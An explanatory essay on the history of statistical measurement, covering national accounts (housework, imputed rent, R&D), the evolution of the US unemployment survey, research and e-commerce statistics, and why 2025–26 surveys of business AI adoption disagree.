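Kuznets was unsure whether to count housework. According to Kane, he wrote in the 1934 Senate report that it belonged in national income in principle, but he left it out because the data were too poor. Three years later he asked whether it was economic activity at all or "part of life in general". Colin Clark told the Washington meeting that Norway and Hungary included a value for unpaid domestic work, so leaving it out was a choice.

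Accountants treated houses differently. Suppose two neighbours own identical houses, and each moves into the other's and pays rent. If only actual rents counted, national income would rise even though both families live as they did before. To avoid this, accountants estimate the rent that owners would pay if they were tenants, using the rents of the many similar houses that do have tenants. Estimating a value for a transaction that never happened is called imputation. Critics had faulted Willford King for imputing the services of people's own homes and belongings, but Kuznets added imputed rent to his own estimates in 1937, and the Commerce Department did so in 1947. The result is still odd, because the accounts include the value of living in one's own house but leave out the work of cleaning it oneself.

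Banks raised a similar problem, because they often charge depositors no fee and earn their money from the interest they collect. Jaszi imagined an economy in which industry sells goods for 100, paying 70 in wages and 30 to banks, which spend 21 on staff and keep 9 as profit. Accountants impute a charge of 30 for the banks' free services. National output is 130 if the depositors are households, because the charge counts as consumption, but 100 if they are businesses, because it counts as a business cost. Jaszi found this disturbing, because the same people do the same work in both cases.

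### Phyllis Deane in central Africa

These questions were fairly small in Britain or the United States, where people bought most of what they used, but in much of Africa they affected a large part of the economy. Kuznets had already ruled out a universal method in an encyclopaedia article of the early 1930s, because families produced far more for themselves in some places than in others, according to the extract *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* from Columbia University Press.

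Phyllis Deane tested how widely the British method could be applied by trying to draw up accounts for Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. She joined the project in 1941 at age 23, according to The Conversation's *Women's unpaid work must be included in GDP calculations*, and worked under a committee that included Stone and Austin Robinson. *Measuring National Income in Colonial Territories* (Deane, 1946) describes her attempt, for which she used whatever papers she could find in wartime Britain.

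Deane first had to decide whose income to measure. Foreign firms, chiefly mining companies, took about £5.4 million in profits out of a total of £13 million in 1938. That money was a poor guide to how the residents lived, but the colonial government depended on taxing it. She therefore drew up one set of tables without the firms' profits and another with them.

Food that families grew and ate themselves was harder to count, and this subsistence production made up between 35% and 40% of African income. Because no money changed hands, Deane couldn't measure income and spending separately and compare them, so she had to enter the same estimate for both. She could still check it roughly by comparing acreage and yields with the size of the population and what people ate. She had to estimate the yields too, because agricultural officers reported harvests in words. She took a "good" maize crop to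 mean 600 to 800 pounds an acre.

Deane then needed a price. If a village grows 750,000 pounds of maize and sells 50,000, the price of the part it sells may be a poor guide to the value of the rest. She tried starting from the price at the railway and subtracting the cost of transport, but 80 miles from the line, transport cost more than the maize was worth. Beyond a certain distance, she used the customary local price instead.

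Women did much of this work, and in some districts most of it. *What is an economy?*, a history of women's work in national accounting, recounts how Deane included subsistence farming although her advisers preferred to leave out anything that was not bought or sold. She then found no obvious place to stop, because the same women sowed, harvested, ground and cooked the corn. She asked why, "if we include any of these unpaid services," we should exclude any. In practice she valued corn as meal, so her figures counted grinding but not cooking. She thought it illogical to count women's work on the land but not their cooking or gathering of firewood, but she also saw that including all of it in some colonies and not in others would make their figures harder to compare.

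Imputed rent didn't suit rural huts either. A hut lasted five years at most, and nobody would buy or rent one, so Deane gave it no annual rental value. She thought the sturdier houses in the towns should have one.

Kuznets thought that ignoring unpaid production could do damage. A government that looked only at the market might promote industry in ways that destroyed household production before the new industries could replace it. Its national income figures would include the added industrial output but not the lost household production.

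### Waring's objection

Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former member of parliament, made the most famous attack on the production boundary in *If Women Counted* (1988). She contrasted Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who rises at four in the morning to fetch water and spends her day on household work, with Ben, an American serviceman who sits underground waiting for an order to launch a nuclear missile. The accountants counted Ben's work as production but not Tendai's. Waring argued that governments overlook people whose work they do not measure. For instance, a pump that saves women hours of walking may look like a poor investment if nobody values those hours in money.

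The accountants made a partial concession in their 1993 revision of the UN's System of National Accounts, which counted all goods that households produce for themselves, including water they carry home. It still excluded cooking, cleaning and childcare for one's own family. The accountants argued that these services have no market price and little effect on the rest of the economy, since the family that produces them also consumes them. Including large imputed sums would also make it harder to follow the money flows that matter for inflation. And because labour statisticians define employment by what the accounts count as production, nearly every adult would count as employed, leaving almost no unemployment to measure.

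The argument about prices is unconvincing, because national accountants already impute rents for millions of houses. The argument about unemployment is better, because including housework would make the figures less useful for one of their purposes. But leaving housework out also distorts measured growth. When a parent takes a paid job and buys the childcare she used to provide herself, GDP rises by her output and by the childcare, with no deduction for the unpaid care she has given up. In 2012, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that including household production would have raised American GDP by 39% in 1965 but only 26% in 2010. They published the estimate in a satellite account, a separate table consistent with the main accounts. This is probably the best answer to Waring, since it gives housework a value without making GDP less useful to the central bank, although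 a separate table will never get as much attention as GDP.

### When software became investment

Accountants have also reclassified some spending from running costs to investment. They long treated most software as a running cost, like flour, even when a business used it for years. Suppose the baker from the first example pays a programmer 10 for software to plan the ovens, and the price of bread stays at 250. Under the old rule, the baker subtracts the 10 along with the flour, so the baker's value added falls from 90 to 80. The programmer's value added is 10, and GDP is still 250. If the software counts as investment, it is a final product, like a new oven. The baker's value added is then 90, and GDP is 260 for the same bread and software.

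The United States made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013. Companies do much of their research for themselves, so it never has a buyer. The accountants therefore count it as an asset the company has produced, and usually value it at what the research cost. Government research was already in GDP as government spending, so reclassifying it added only an allowance for depreciation.

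The 2013 revision raised American GDP for 2012 by about $560 billion, or 3.6%. Research accounted for roughly $400 billion of this, and most of the rest came from better data and from treating films, books and similar works as investment. Net product, the kind of measure Kuznets preferred, rose less because accountants subtract the value that software and research lose as they go out of date.

There was a good case for both changes. A company that spends on research instead of machinery is still preparing for future production, yet under the old rule GDP fell when companies made that switch. But changing the definition of GDP also changes every figure that depends on it. If a government's debt equalled 100% of GDP, a 3.6% upward revision to GDP would lower the ratio to about 96.5%, even if the government repaid nothing. The European Union changed its treatment of research only in 2014, so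 for about a year American GDP included business research that European GDP mostly left out.

Sutch notes in *National Income and Product Accounts* that the Bureau of Economic Analysis periodically reworks its entire historical record. This keeps its figures comparable over time. In 2013 it carried research spending back to 1929, which prevented a break in the series, although the evidence for the early years is much thinner than for the later ones. The UN's 2025 revision, which treats data as an asset, will require the same kind of work.

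The bureau can do this because it keeps the components of GDP and can add them up again under a new rule. But if an agency asks businesses only whether they use AI and later widens its definition of AI, it cannot tell which of the firms that answered "no" would have answered "yes" to the new question.

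## How did survey takers learn to count unemployment, research and online sales?

Survey takers who change a definition usually can't revise the old figures to match, as national accountants can, because they can't go back and ask past respondents the new question. The US government first asked the whole country about unemployment in 1880, and it took until about 1940 to find a definition that lasted. Statisticians later had similar trouble with research, because laboratories disagreed about what the word covered, but they had much less trouble with online sales.

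### The disputed count of 1930

Early census takers asked about unemployment only if a person had a "gainful occupation", meaning they usually worked for pay or profit. The Census Bureau dropped even these questions in 1920, just as a major recession was starting (Card 2011, *Origins of the Unemployment Rate*). Estimates of the number out of work at the worst of that recession ranged from 3.5 million to 5.5 million.

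The Bureau brought the questions back for 1930. That spring, its enumerators found that 5.0% of gainful workers were out of work, able to work and looking for a job. Another 1.6% were on layoff and not yet looking. The first results came out in June, and many politicians thought they were too low. Mary van Kleeck, who had chaired a committee on labour statistics, complained that they did not cover people who worked part time and wanted more hours.

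Congress ordered another count in 21 cities in January 1931. There, the share of gainful workers without a job and looking for one had risen from 8.2% to 20.4% in about nine months. This confirmed that the slump was serious. The spring figure may still have been about right for the spring, since the economy had been collapsing in between, but a census taken every ten years was no use for following a depression.

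### A card in the post

By 1937 the government had been fighting unemployment for eight years without knowing how many people were unemployed. TIME's *RELIEF* describes the rival plans for counting them. The columnist Hugh Johnson wanted compulsory registration, like the wartime draft, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. wanted a door-to-door census costing $20 million. Congress provided $5 million and chose voluntary registration. In November, postmen delivered a form to each household, and anyone without enough work was supposed to fill it in and post it back.

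This method can miscount the unemployed because it relies on who returns a form. Some jobless people will not bother to reply, or will be ashamed to, and some people with jobs may reply in the hope of getting help. Collecting more forms does not solve the problem, because nobody knows who is missing.

The Census Bureau's statisticians expected this and got money for a check. Postmen on a random sample of routes went back and interviewed the families there, about 2% of the country's households according to Gallup. They found more unemployed people than had registered. The check also produced an unemployment rate with a margin of error, which the forms could not. The Bureau published the rate, 20.2% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, within about a month of the interviews.

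The margin covered only sampling error. The check counted people on government relief projects as unemployed, and without them the rate was 16.4%. That choice of definition changed the rate by 3.8 points, about four times the published margin. Postmen also could not visit homes without postal delivery, where about 18% of the population lived, so the national totals were less accurate than the rate for the areas they visited.

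### What did you do last week?

The 1937 check was the first American count to define the whole labour force by what people had done in a particular week. Census takers in 1930 had asked whether people were at work the day before, but they asked only those with an occupation.

Imagine a family in which the father, a machinist, has lost his job. The mother has kept house for fifteen years and is now looking for work in a shop. Their son has just left school and is looking for his first job. The grandfather stopped working years ago but still calls himself a carpenter. In 1930 a census taker would have recorded the father as unemployed and might have listed the grandfather as a worker. The census taker probably would not have asked the mother or the son whether they were looking for work, because neither had an occupation.

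In 1937 the postman asked whether each member of the family had worked for pay or profit during the week of 14–20 November. If not, he asked whether they wanted work, were able to work and were actively looking. Under these rules, the father, mother and son all count as unemployed, and the grandfather is outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number who are either working or unemployed.

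Asking about a particular week gives people something definite to remember. Two men with the same history may disagree about whether they are "really" carpenters, but they can usually say whether they worked last week. John Webb, one of the officials who developed the idea, pointed out that looking for work is an activity, like working, so people can report it in the same way.

### What a sample can tell you

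The other novelty of the 1937 check was probability sampling, in which people are selected at random and everyone has a known chance of selection. The Census Bureau had never before used a scientific sample for the whole country. The great advantage of probability sampling is that statisticians can calculate how much the result is likely to vary from one sample to another.

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of answers. Suppose 20% of the 10,000 people in a survey are unemployed. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 will give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is about 0.8 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The size of the country hardly matters, provided the sample is a small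 part of the population.

This formula requires 10,000 independent answers, which a postal route does not provide. Neighbours often work at the same factory and lose their jobs together, so the tenth family on a street adds less information than the first. A 2% sample in 1937 would have included several hundred thousand workers, for which the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.1 points. The published margin was nine times as wide, probably because the Bureau had sampled whole routes. The modern survey has the same problem in a milder form. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) gives the survey's standard error for April 1996 as 0.107 points. Software that ignored the sample design gave 0.075, and the difference is equivalent to losing half the sample.

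The formula also leaves out errors caused by people who don't answer or who misunderstand the question. Suppose interviewers call on 10,000 people in the labour force, of whom 2,000 are unemployed. They find 90% of the unemployed at home but only 70% of those with jobs. They will record 1,800 unemployed people among 7,400 answers, a rate of 24.3% with a margin of about one point. The true rate of 20% is far outside that margin. If they called on 100,000 people and found the same shares at home, the margin would shrink but the recorded rate would still be 24.3%.

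### The monthly survey

The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave unemployed people jobs on public projects, turned the 1937 method into a monthly survey. The survey began in December 1939 in 64 counties, and each household stayed in the sample for six months.

The 1940 census offered a good test of the new survey, because census takers asked everybody very similar questions. Both counts found about 45 million people in work, but the survey found more unemployed people. An official panel later concluded that the survey was probably closer to the truth, even though the census was far larger. Card does not say why, but a small group of interviewers is easier to train than a large number of temporary census takers.

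At first the WPA counted some people as unemployed even though they were not looking for work, including those who believed there was none to find. The Census Bureau took over the survey in 1942 and later suspected that interviewers were "jumping to conclusions" about what people did. They might, for example, record a student with an evening job only as a student. From July 1945 interviewers asked for each person's main activity in the past week, then asked everyone who had not named work whether they had also done any paid work. The Bureau also dropped the question about why people were not looking for work. Since then, the official unemployment rate has excluded "discouraged workers", who have given up looking.

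The economist Clarence Long thought the measure had no basis in theory. He wrote in 1942 that it was not unemployment but "some magnitude of illegitimate conception with the courtesy title". He was right that it lacked a theory, since economists did not start to develop a theory of job search until the 1960s. But the measure worked without one. Interviewers could apply the definition the same way every month, and in 1947 an international conference of labour statisticians adopted it as a standard for other countries.

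The people it left out were a more serious problem. When a man stops looking for work because every factory in town has closed, the unemployment rate goes down. The government eventually published another measure that includes such discouraged workers and kept the main one as it was, much as it later did with housework in the national accounts.

### Running the old and new questions together

The monthly survey became the Current Population Survey (CPS), which is still the source of the American unemployment rate. By the 1980s some of its wording was out of date. The manual told interviewers to ask anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the week "keeping house or something else". They asked almost everyone else about "working or something else". The word "layoff" used to mean a temporary stoppage, after which the firm would call its workers back, but by the late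 1980s most people used it to mean losing a job permanently.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, had wanted to make some changes earlier, but it could not afford a large enough overlap between the old and new versions of the survey. Without an overlap, nobody could have told whether a change in the rate came from unemployment itself or from the new questions. The BTOS has the same problem, because the Census Bureau has reworded its question about AI.

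This time there was money for a proper test. From July 1992 to December 1993, interviewers used the new questionnaire with a separate sample of 12,000 households, while the main sample of 60,000 continued with the old one. The separate sample had a higher unemployment rate, and the Bureau expected the new questionnaire to raise the official rate by about 0.5 percentage points.

In January 1994 the two samples swapped questionnaires. If the new questions had caused the gap, the separate sample should now have had the lower rate. But its rate was still higher, so the sample itself or the way interviewers worked in it must have been different.

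Polivka and Miller separated the effect of the new questionnaire, q, from the effect of being in the separate sample, s. Before the swap, the separate sample's rate should be higher than the main sample's by s + q. After it, the main sample has the new questionnaire, so the gap should be s − q. Using all the data from October 1992 to May 1994, they estimated s at 0.41 points and q at only 0.08. Their sum, 0.49, is almost exactly the half point that the Bureau had at first attributed to the questionnaire. The standard error of q was also about 0.08, so the new questions may not have changed the overall rate.

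They had to assume that each questionnaire had the same effect in both samples, which they could not prove from the data. But other researchers also arrived at about 0.08 using payroll figures and unemployment insurance claims. To explain the rest of the gap, supervisors suggested that interviewers on the smaller survey had more time to go back to people who had not replied, because they had fewer households to visit.

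The new questions did change some details that the total did not show. They raised the unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69%, which would have turned the published 1993 rate of 3.2% into about 5.4%. They also changed the reasons people gave for being unemployed. Under the old wording, a woman who had left a job, spent two years at home with a child and then started looking for work might say that she had quit her job. The new questionnaire asked what she was doing just before she began to look, so she would count as returning to the labour market. The share of unemployed people classified this way rose by nearly eight percentage points.

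The Bureau did not revise its published historical figures. Instead, Polivka and Miller supplied adjustment factors for researchers who wanted to compare the years before and after 1994. Financial Advisor's later column *What's Really Wrong With the Unemployment Rate* still repeats the first estimate, since corrected, that the changes raised the rate by half a point.

### What counts as research?

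Counting research was harder in one respect, because many firms did not know whether they did any. In 1920 the US National Research Council began to publish a directory of industrial laboratories. According to Godin's *What is Science?* (2007), the Council took a "liberal interpretation" and let each firm decide what research was, so one company might count testing a batch of steel as research while another treated it as routine production. The Council was still leaving the decision to firms in 1941.

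Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School found that differences in accounting could change the figures for industrial research by up to 20%. In the early 1950s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which firms could take on research contracts, and Anthony surveyed them with a list of what to count. The list included pilot plants and design but excluded market research, legal work and technical services. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds science, extended his approach to universities and government. In 1956 it published its first national total, $5.4 billion for 1953 (Godin 2009, *The Making of Science, Technology…*).

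About two thirds of the money went on development, which means turning research into products and processes. Simon Kuznets thought this was "a job of adjustment" and not invention. But development was too important to industry and the armed forces to leave out, so it remained part of "research and development", or R&D.

Other countries were running their own surveys by then, but they disagreed about whether to include the social sciences, geological exploration and spending on buildings. The OECD asked the British economist Christopher Freeman to draft common rules. In his draft, Freeman complained that most countries took more trouble to count their chickens and record the price of eggs than to count their research scientists. Experts from the OECD's member countries approved the rules at Frascati, near Rome, in June 1963. The rules became the OECD's *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys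 of Research and Development* (1963), better known as the Frascati Manual.

The first edition defined fundamental research, applied research and development separately, and told statisticians how to distinguish them from teaching, routine testing and production. A single definition of R&D followed in 1970. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) gives the current definition, which is creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and find new uses for it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

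The manual illustrates these tests with examples. A routine autopsy to find the cause of a death is medical care, but a special study of deaths to find the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Developing a new way to measure temperature is R&D, but recording the temperature every day is not. Building a prototype counts if engineers are trying to find out whether an idea works, but not if they already know it works and need the prototype only to get a safety certificate. The work in each pair may look much the same, so the statistician has to ask what it is for and whether anyone already knows the answer.

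These rules made comparison possible but did not guarantee it. Under the 1963 manual, countries designed their own questionnaires and samples. In the 1970s the OECD compared spending on university research and found that some countries spent twice as much as others but reported similar numbers of researchers. Some had left out university hospitals, and others had replaced surveys with old estimates of how professors divided their time. The OECD thought the results so poor that it refused to publish the report. The word "systematic" also favours large laboratories. A small engineering firm may do research in its drawing office, call it design, and never report it.

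The manual's 1963 edition told statisticians to devise a link between the old series and the new one if they had to change one of its definitions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was trying to devise such a link thirty years later.

### An order placed online

Online sales were easier for the Census Bureau to measure. Shops had been reporting their monthly sales since 1951, and those totals already included anything sold online, so the Bureau only had to find out how much of the total was online.

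The US Census Bureau published the first official estimate of online sales on 2 March 2000, years after private research firms had begun publishing their own. It estimated from a random sample of more than 12,000 retail firms that Americans had spent $5.3 billion online in the last quarter of 1999. This was 0.64% of retail sales, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures*.

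The definition of an online sale depended on how the buyer and seller made the deal. CME Group gives the current wording, which counts a sale if the buyer places the order, or the two sides negotiate the price and terms, over the internet or another electronic network. The payment doesn't have to be online. Online sales therefore include a coat that a customer orders on a website and pays for in cash on delivery, but not one that a customer looks at online and then buys in the shop.

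Some private estimates were higher. The journalist Tweney (2000) pointed out that the official figure left out travel and financial services, and that the government had less reason than most research firms to publish an inflated number. Nextgov's *Numbers show reality of e-sales* (2000) reported that state and city leaders were arguing about whether to tax online purchases. The official figure was immediately useful because it gave both sides a rough idea of how much a tax might raise. A 6% tax on all $5.3 billion would have raised about $320 million that quarter.

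The Bureau published margins of error and corrected its earlier figures as more data came in. According to its February 2001 announcement, reproduced in *e-commerce press* (2001), online sales in the last quarter of 2000 were $8.686 billion, up 67.1% from a year before, plus or minus 4.3 points. These figures imply that the Bureau had by then lowered its first estimate for the last quarter of 1999 from $5.3 billion to about $5.2 billion.

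Retail sales received most of the attention, but about 94% of electronic commerce in 2000 was between businesses. Many companies had been ordering from each other over private networks long before the web. A wider Census Bureau study found that manufacturers took orders worth $485 billion electronically in 1999, 12% of their shipments. The retail figure was accurate for what it covered, but it was a poor measure of how far business had moved online.

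The retail series has lasted well, partly because its definition does not depend on a particular device. Hardly anybody shopped by phone app in 1999, but the same definition covers app orders. The Census Bureau (2020) reports that the online share of retail sales rose from 0.6% at the end of 1999 to 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020. It was 16.2% in early 2025.

### Sixty years, fifty years and seven

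All three counts became reliable when statisticians stopped asking people to describe themselves and asked what they had done. Surveys replaced "are you a worker?" with "did you work last week?", and a firm that called itself a research company had to show a project with an uncertain outcome. Each definition left out something important, such as discouraged workers, research in the drawing office or shoppers who only browse online. Statisticians accepted these gaps because they could apply each definition consistently.

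Learning to count each of these took a very different length of time. Unemployment took about sixty years from the first census question to a regular monthly survey, or about twenty counting from the guesses of the early 1920s. Godin says a standard definition of research took fifty years, from 1920 to 1970. Online sales took no more than about seven years. There was hardly anything to count in 1993, when the web had only 50 sites, as Clinton (2000) recalled in *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales*.

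The Census Bureau was quick to measure online sales because it already had a sample of shops, the shops kept records of their orders, and every order had a date and a price. It has a sample for AI too, but an accounting firm that uses software to sort transactions has no order to look up, and may have no record of which tasks the software did.

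## How many businesses and workers use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

The Census Bureau has no records of AI use, so it relies on the memory and judgment of whoever fills in its survey form. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is still the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, which was about one in four in early autumn 2026. Other careful surveys have produced figures two or even four times as high. Much of the gap disappears after adjusting for who answered and how the statisticians counted them, but a good deal remains.

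### A question every two weeks

The Bureau first asked about AI in its Annual Business Survey, which goes to about 300,000 firms in most years. The 2018 survey listed ten technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition, and asked firms which they had used in 2017 (Dinlersoz 2024, *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses*). The 2019 survey asked about AI by name, covered the previous three years, and aimed to find only "significant" use in production. Answers that old were not much help after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In September 2023 the Bureau added two questions about AI to the BTOS, which it had started the year before to follow business conditions. One is about current use and the other is about expected use in the next six months.

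According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of 1.2 million businesses every year and divides it into six panels that take turns, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Replying is voluntary and takes about nine minutes, by the estimate in the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). The sample leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations, government and any business without employees, so the survey doesn't count AI use by a tax office or a freelance translator, for example.

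The question on current use covers the previous two weeks, and respondents can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". The Bureau calculates the rate of use as the share of all answers that are "yes", including the "do not know" answers in the total. In late 2025, a tenth of respondents did not know, and excluding them would have raised the published rate from 18% to about 20%.

Only about one business in ten replies to the survey, and this low response rate is a bigger worry than sampling error. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 respondents over the winter of 2025–26, or roughly 20,000 in each two-week round, which is enough to keep sampling error small. If a quarter of 20,000 respondents use AI, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

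The Bureau corrects for some of this by giving more weight to the kinds of business that reply least. If restaurants reply half as often as law firms of the same size, each restaurant's answer gets about twice the weight. But weights cannot correct for differences between law firms of the same size in the same state. If the firms that use AI are more likely to answer an online questionnaire, the published rate will be too high. It will be too low if those firms are busier and ignore the questionnaire. The Bureau warns that it would need special experiments or independent data to measure these errors.

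### From 3.7% to 24.6%

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said they used AI in September 2023. Goldschlag gives 4.6% for the beginning of 2024 and 10% for September 2025. The Bureau then reworded the question. Figures from after that change come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table kept by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare companies.

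| Period | Used AI in producing goods or services | Used AI in any business function |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | |
| Early 2024 | 4.6% | |
| September 2025 | 10% | |
| 3–16 November 2025 | | 17.3% |
| 26 January–8 February 2026 | | 17.5% |
| 20 April–3 May 2026 | | 19.5% |
| 13–26 July 2026 | | 21.8% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | | 24.6% |

Kent Applied's figures match the Census Bureau's where the two overlap. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives a national rate of 19.8% for the round that closed on 3 May 2026. Kent Applied lists the same rate under 19 April because it dates each figure by the two weeks that the question covered, while the Bureau uses the two weeks in which businesses replied.

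The rate does not go up in every round. It fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026, but a different panel was answering. That panel's rate had been 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, so use within it had risen slightly. Allen averages four rounds to smooth out such differences, and one or two rounds are probably too few to establish a trend.

Even an average can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing that AI adoption among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. By then the new wording had interrupted the series, so nobody can tell how long the dip would have lasted. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

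Among smaller businesses, AI use varies little with size. Willison's averages up to early October are 23.8% for businesses with 20 to 49 employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four. The smallest may report relatively high use because their owners often fill in the form themselves and count their own use of a chatbot as the business's.

The rise since November 2025 is probably real. One might suspect that businesses learn to say yes after seeing the same question several times. But the Bureau was due to replace its whole sample at the end of July 2026, and the rate went from 21.5% in the last round before the change to 21.8% in the first round after it. If practice had been inflating the answers, the rate should have dropped. (The next two figures, 24.2% and 25.0%, start another series, because the Bureau had by then renamed AI in the question.)

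### Why the rate jumped in November 2025

Until early October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use "in any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17.3%. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for three rounds in between, but at the previous year's pace of 3.9 points a year, the share would have risen by less than half a point in those six weeks. The new wording therefore added about 7 points.

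The Bureau had framed the old question around production to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, but the two are hard to separate. Goldschlag asks whether a business that has adopted AI only to automate its customer service "uses" AI in the same sense as one whose workers need AI to make what they sell. The distinction is even harder to make in an accounting firm, because letters and advice are a large part of what it sells.

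Allen's figures by industry fit this explanation. In professional services, which include law and accounting, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by only 7.5 points, but that was a 159% increase, which implies that fewer than 5% of manufacturers reported AI under the old wording and about 12% under the new one. Presumably many of these manufacturers used it in the office and not on the factory floor.

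The Bureau prepared the wider questions with cognitive testing, which means interviewing people to check how they understand a question before an agency uses it. The Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan for up to 30 interviews in two rounds, so that staff could revise the questions in between. Someone from each business would fill in the form online while talking to an interviewer, who would find out what they took each question to mean and whether they were looking up the answer or estimating it. The tests ended on 20 June 2025, and the Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) lists the changes. For example, the Bureau replaced a question about applications and technologies with two clearer ones, about AI techniques and about business functions.

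These tests were mainly for a supplement, a set of extra questions that the Bureau put to each panel once that winter. The plan gave priority to businesses that had already reported using AI. It provided for only a few that had answered no, the group that would include firms using AI without realising it. Thirty interviews also cannot show how much a new wording will change the national rate. To measure that, the Bureau would have had to give the old question to a random half of a panel and the new question to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each, it could have measured the difference to within about one percentage point in a single round.

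The old question stopped before the new one started, with no overlap like the one that labour statisticians arranged for the unemployment survey in the 1990s. The result is a break in series, meaning that figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The new question's result for September 2023 can only be guessed. The rate would have been nearly 11% if the new wording always adds 7 points, or about 6% if it always multiplies the rate by about 1.65. Both rules fit November 2025, and the published rates give no way to choose between them. The ratio of the new rate to the old one was also very different in manufacturing and in professional services, so a single rule would be wrong for most industries. The rise in reported adoption from 3.7% to 24.6% therefore combines real growth with the effect of changing the question.

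### Ten firms and a thousand workers

Surveys can also disagree when everybody understands the question and answers it correctly. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, one has 910 staff and the other nine have ten each, so there are 1,000 workers in all. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI, and 30% of the staff in those two firms use it themselves.

In a hypothetical economy of ten firms and 1,000 workers, two firms use AI, so the firm rate is 20%. Those two firms employ 920 of the workers, so the employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, is 92%. The worker rate is the share of workers who use AI themselves. If 30% of the workers at the two firms use it and no one at the other firms does, that is 276 people, or 27.6%.

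The three rates also respond to different events. If the small firm stops using AI, the firm rate halves to 10%, but the employment-weighted rate falls only to 91% and the worker rate to 27.3%. If instead the small firm keeps using AI and the share of the large firm's staff who use it rises to 60%, the worker rate doubles to 54.9% and the other two rates do not change.

The American economy is similarly lopsided, though less extremely. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. Fewer than 1% have 250 or more, but those firms employ 56% of workers.

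### 18%, 41% and 78%

The three surveys that Allen compared from late 2025 differ in more than their weighting:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | About 20,000 businesses in each round | AI in general, with examples such as machine learning and virtual agents | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT | 41% of workers |
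| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Any of seven categories, including robotics and text generation | 78%, employment-weighted |

Allen thinks the biggest cause of the differences is which firms are in each sample and whether the survey counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published a month later, suggests that weighting businesses by employment explains less than Allen supposed. It raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Even among BTOS businesses with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026.

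The definition of AI explains more of the disagreement. The Atlanta Fed, which runs the executive survey, gave respondents a list that included autonomous vehicles and robotics, and counted a firm with any item on the list as using AI. Counting only large language models lowers the employment-weighted rate from 78% to 54%. But the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate was 32%, even though it asks about all kinds of AI and its rate should therefore be higher than 54%.

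Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how the Atlanta Fed and the Census Bureau word the question. An executive who reads "text generation using large language models" on the Atlanta Fed's list is likely to remember the company's chatbot. The examples in the Census Bureau's BTOS in late 2025 were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. A partner in an accounting firm might use ChatGPT every day and not recognise it in that list. Allen adds that businesses accustomed to the old BTOS question may still report only substantial use. These explanations are consistent with the St. Louis Fed's view that measurement accounts for most of the gap between firm surveys.

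Surveys may also disagree because different people answer them. Executives probably know more about their company's AI use than whoever answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey, but they may also feel some pressure to look up to date. Lack of knowledge among BTOS respondents cannot explain much of the disagreement by itself. Even if every business that answered "do not know" had been using AI, the share of firms using it would still have been under 30%.

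At least for workers, the period named in the question affects the result much less than whether the survey counts any use or only daily use. In the population survey in November 2025, 40.7% of respondents said they used generative AI for their job when the question named no period, and 35.2% said they had used it at least once in the previous week. A two-week period like that of the BTOS would presumably give a figure in between. Only 12% had used it every day.

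Which rate to use usually depends on the decision. A legislator estimating how many businesses a rule would reach needs the firm rate, and a training agency needs the worker rate. Allen treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI through their employer. The surveys agree more on the direction of change than on the level of use. The worker rate rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, and the BTOS firm rate was also growing quickly.

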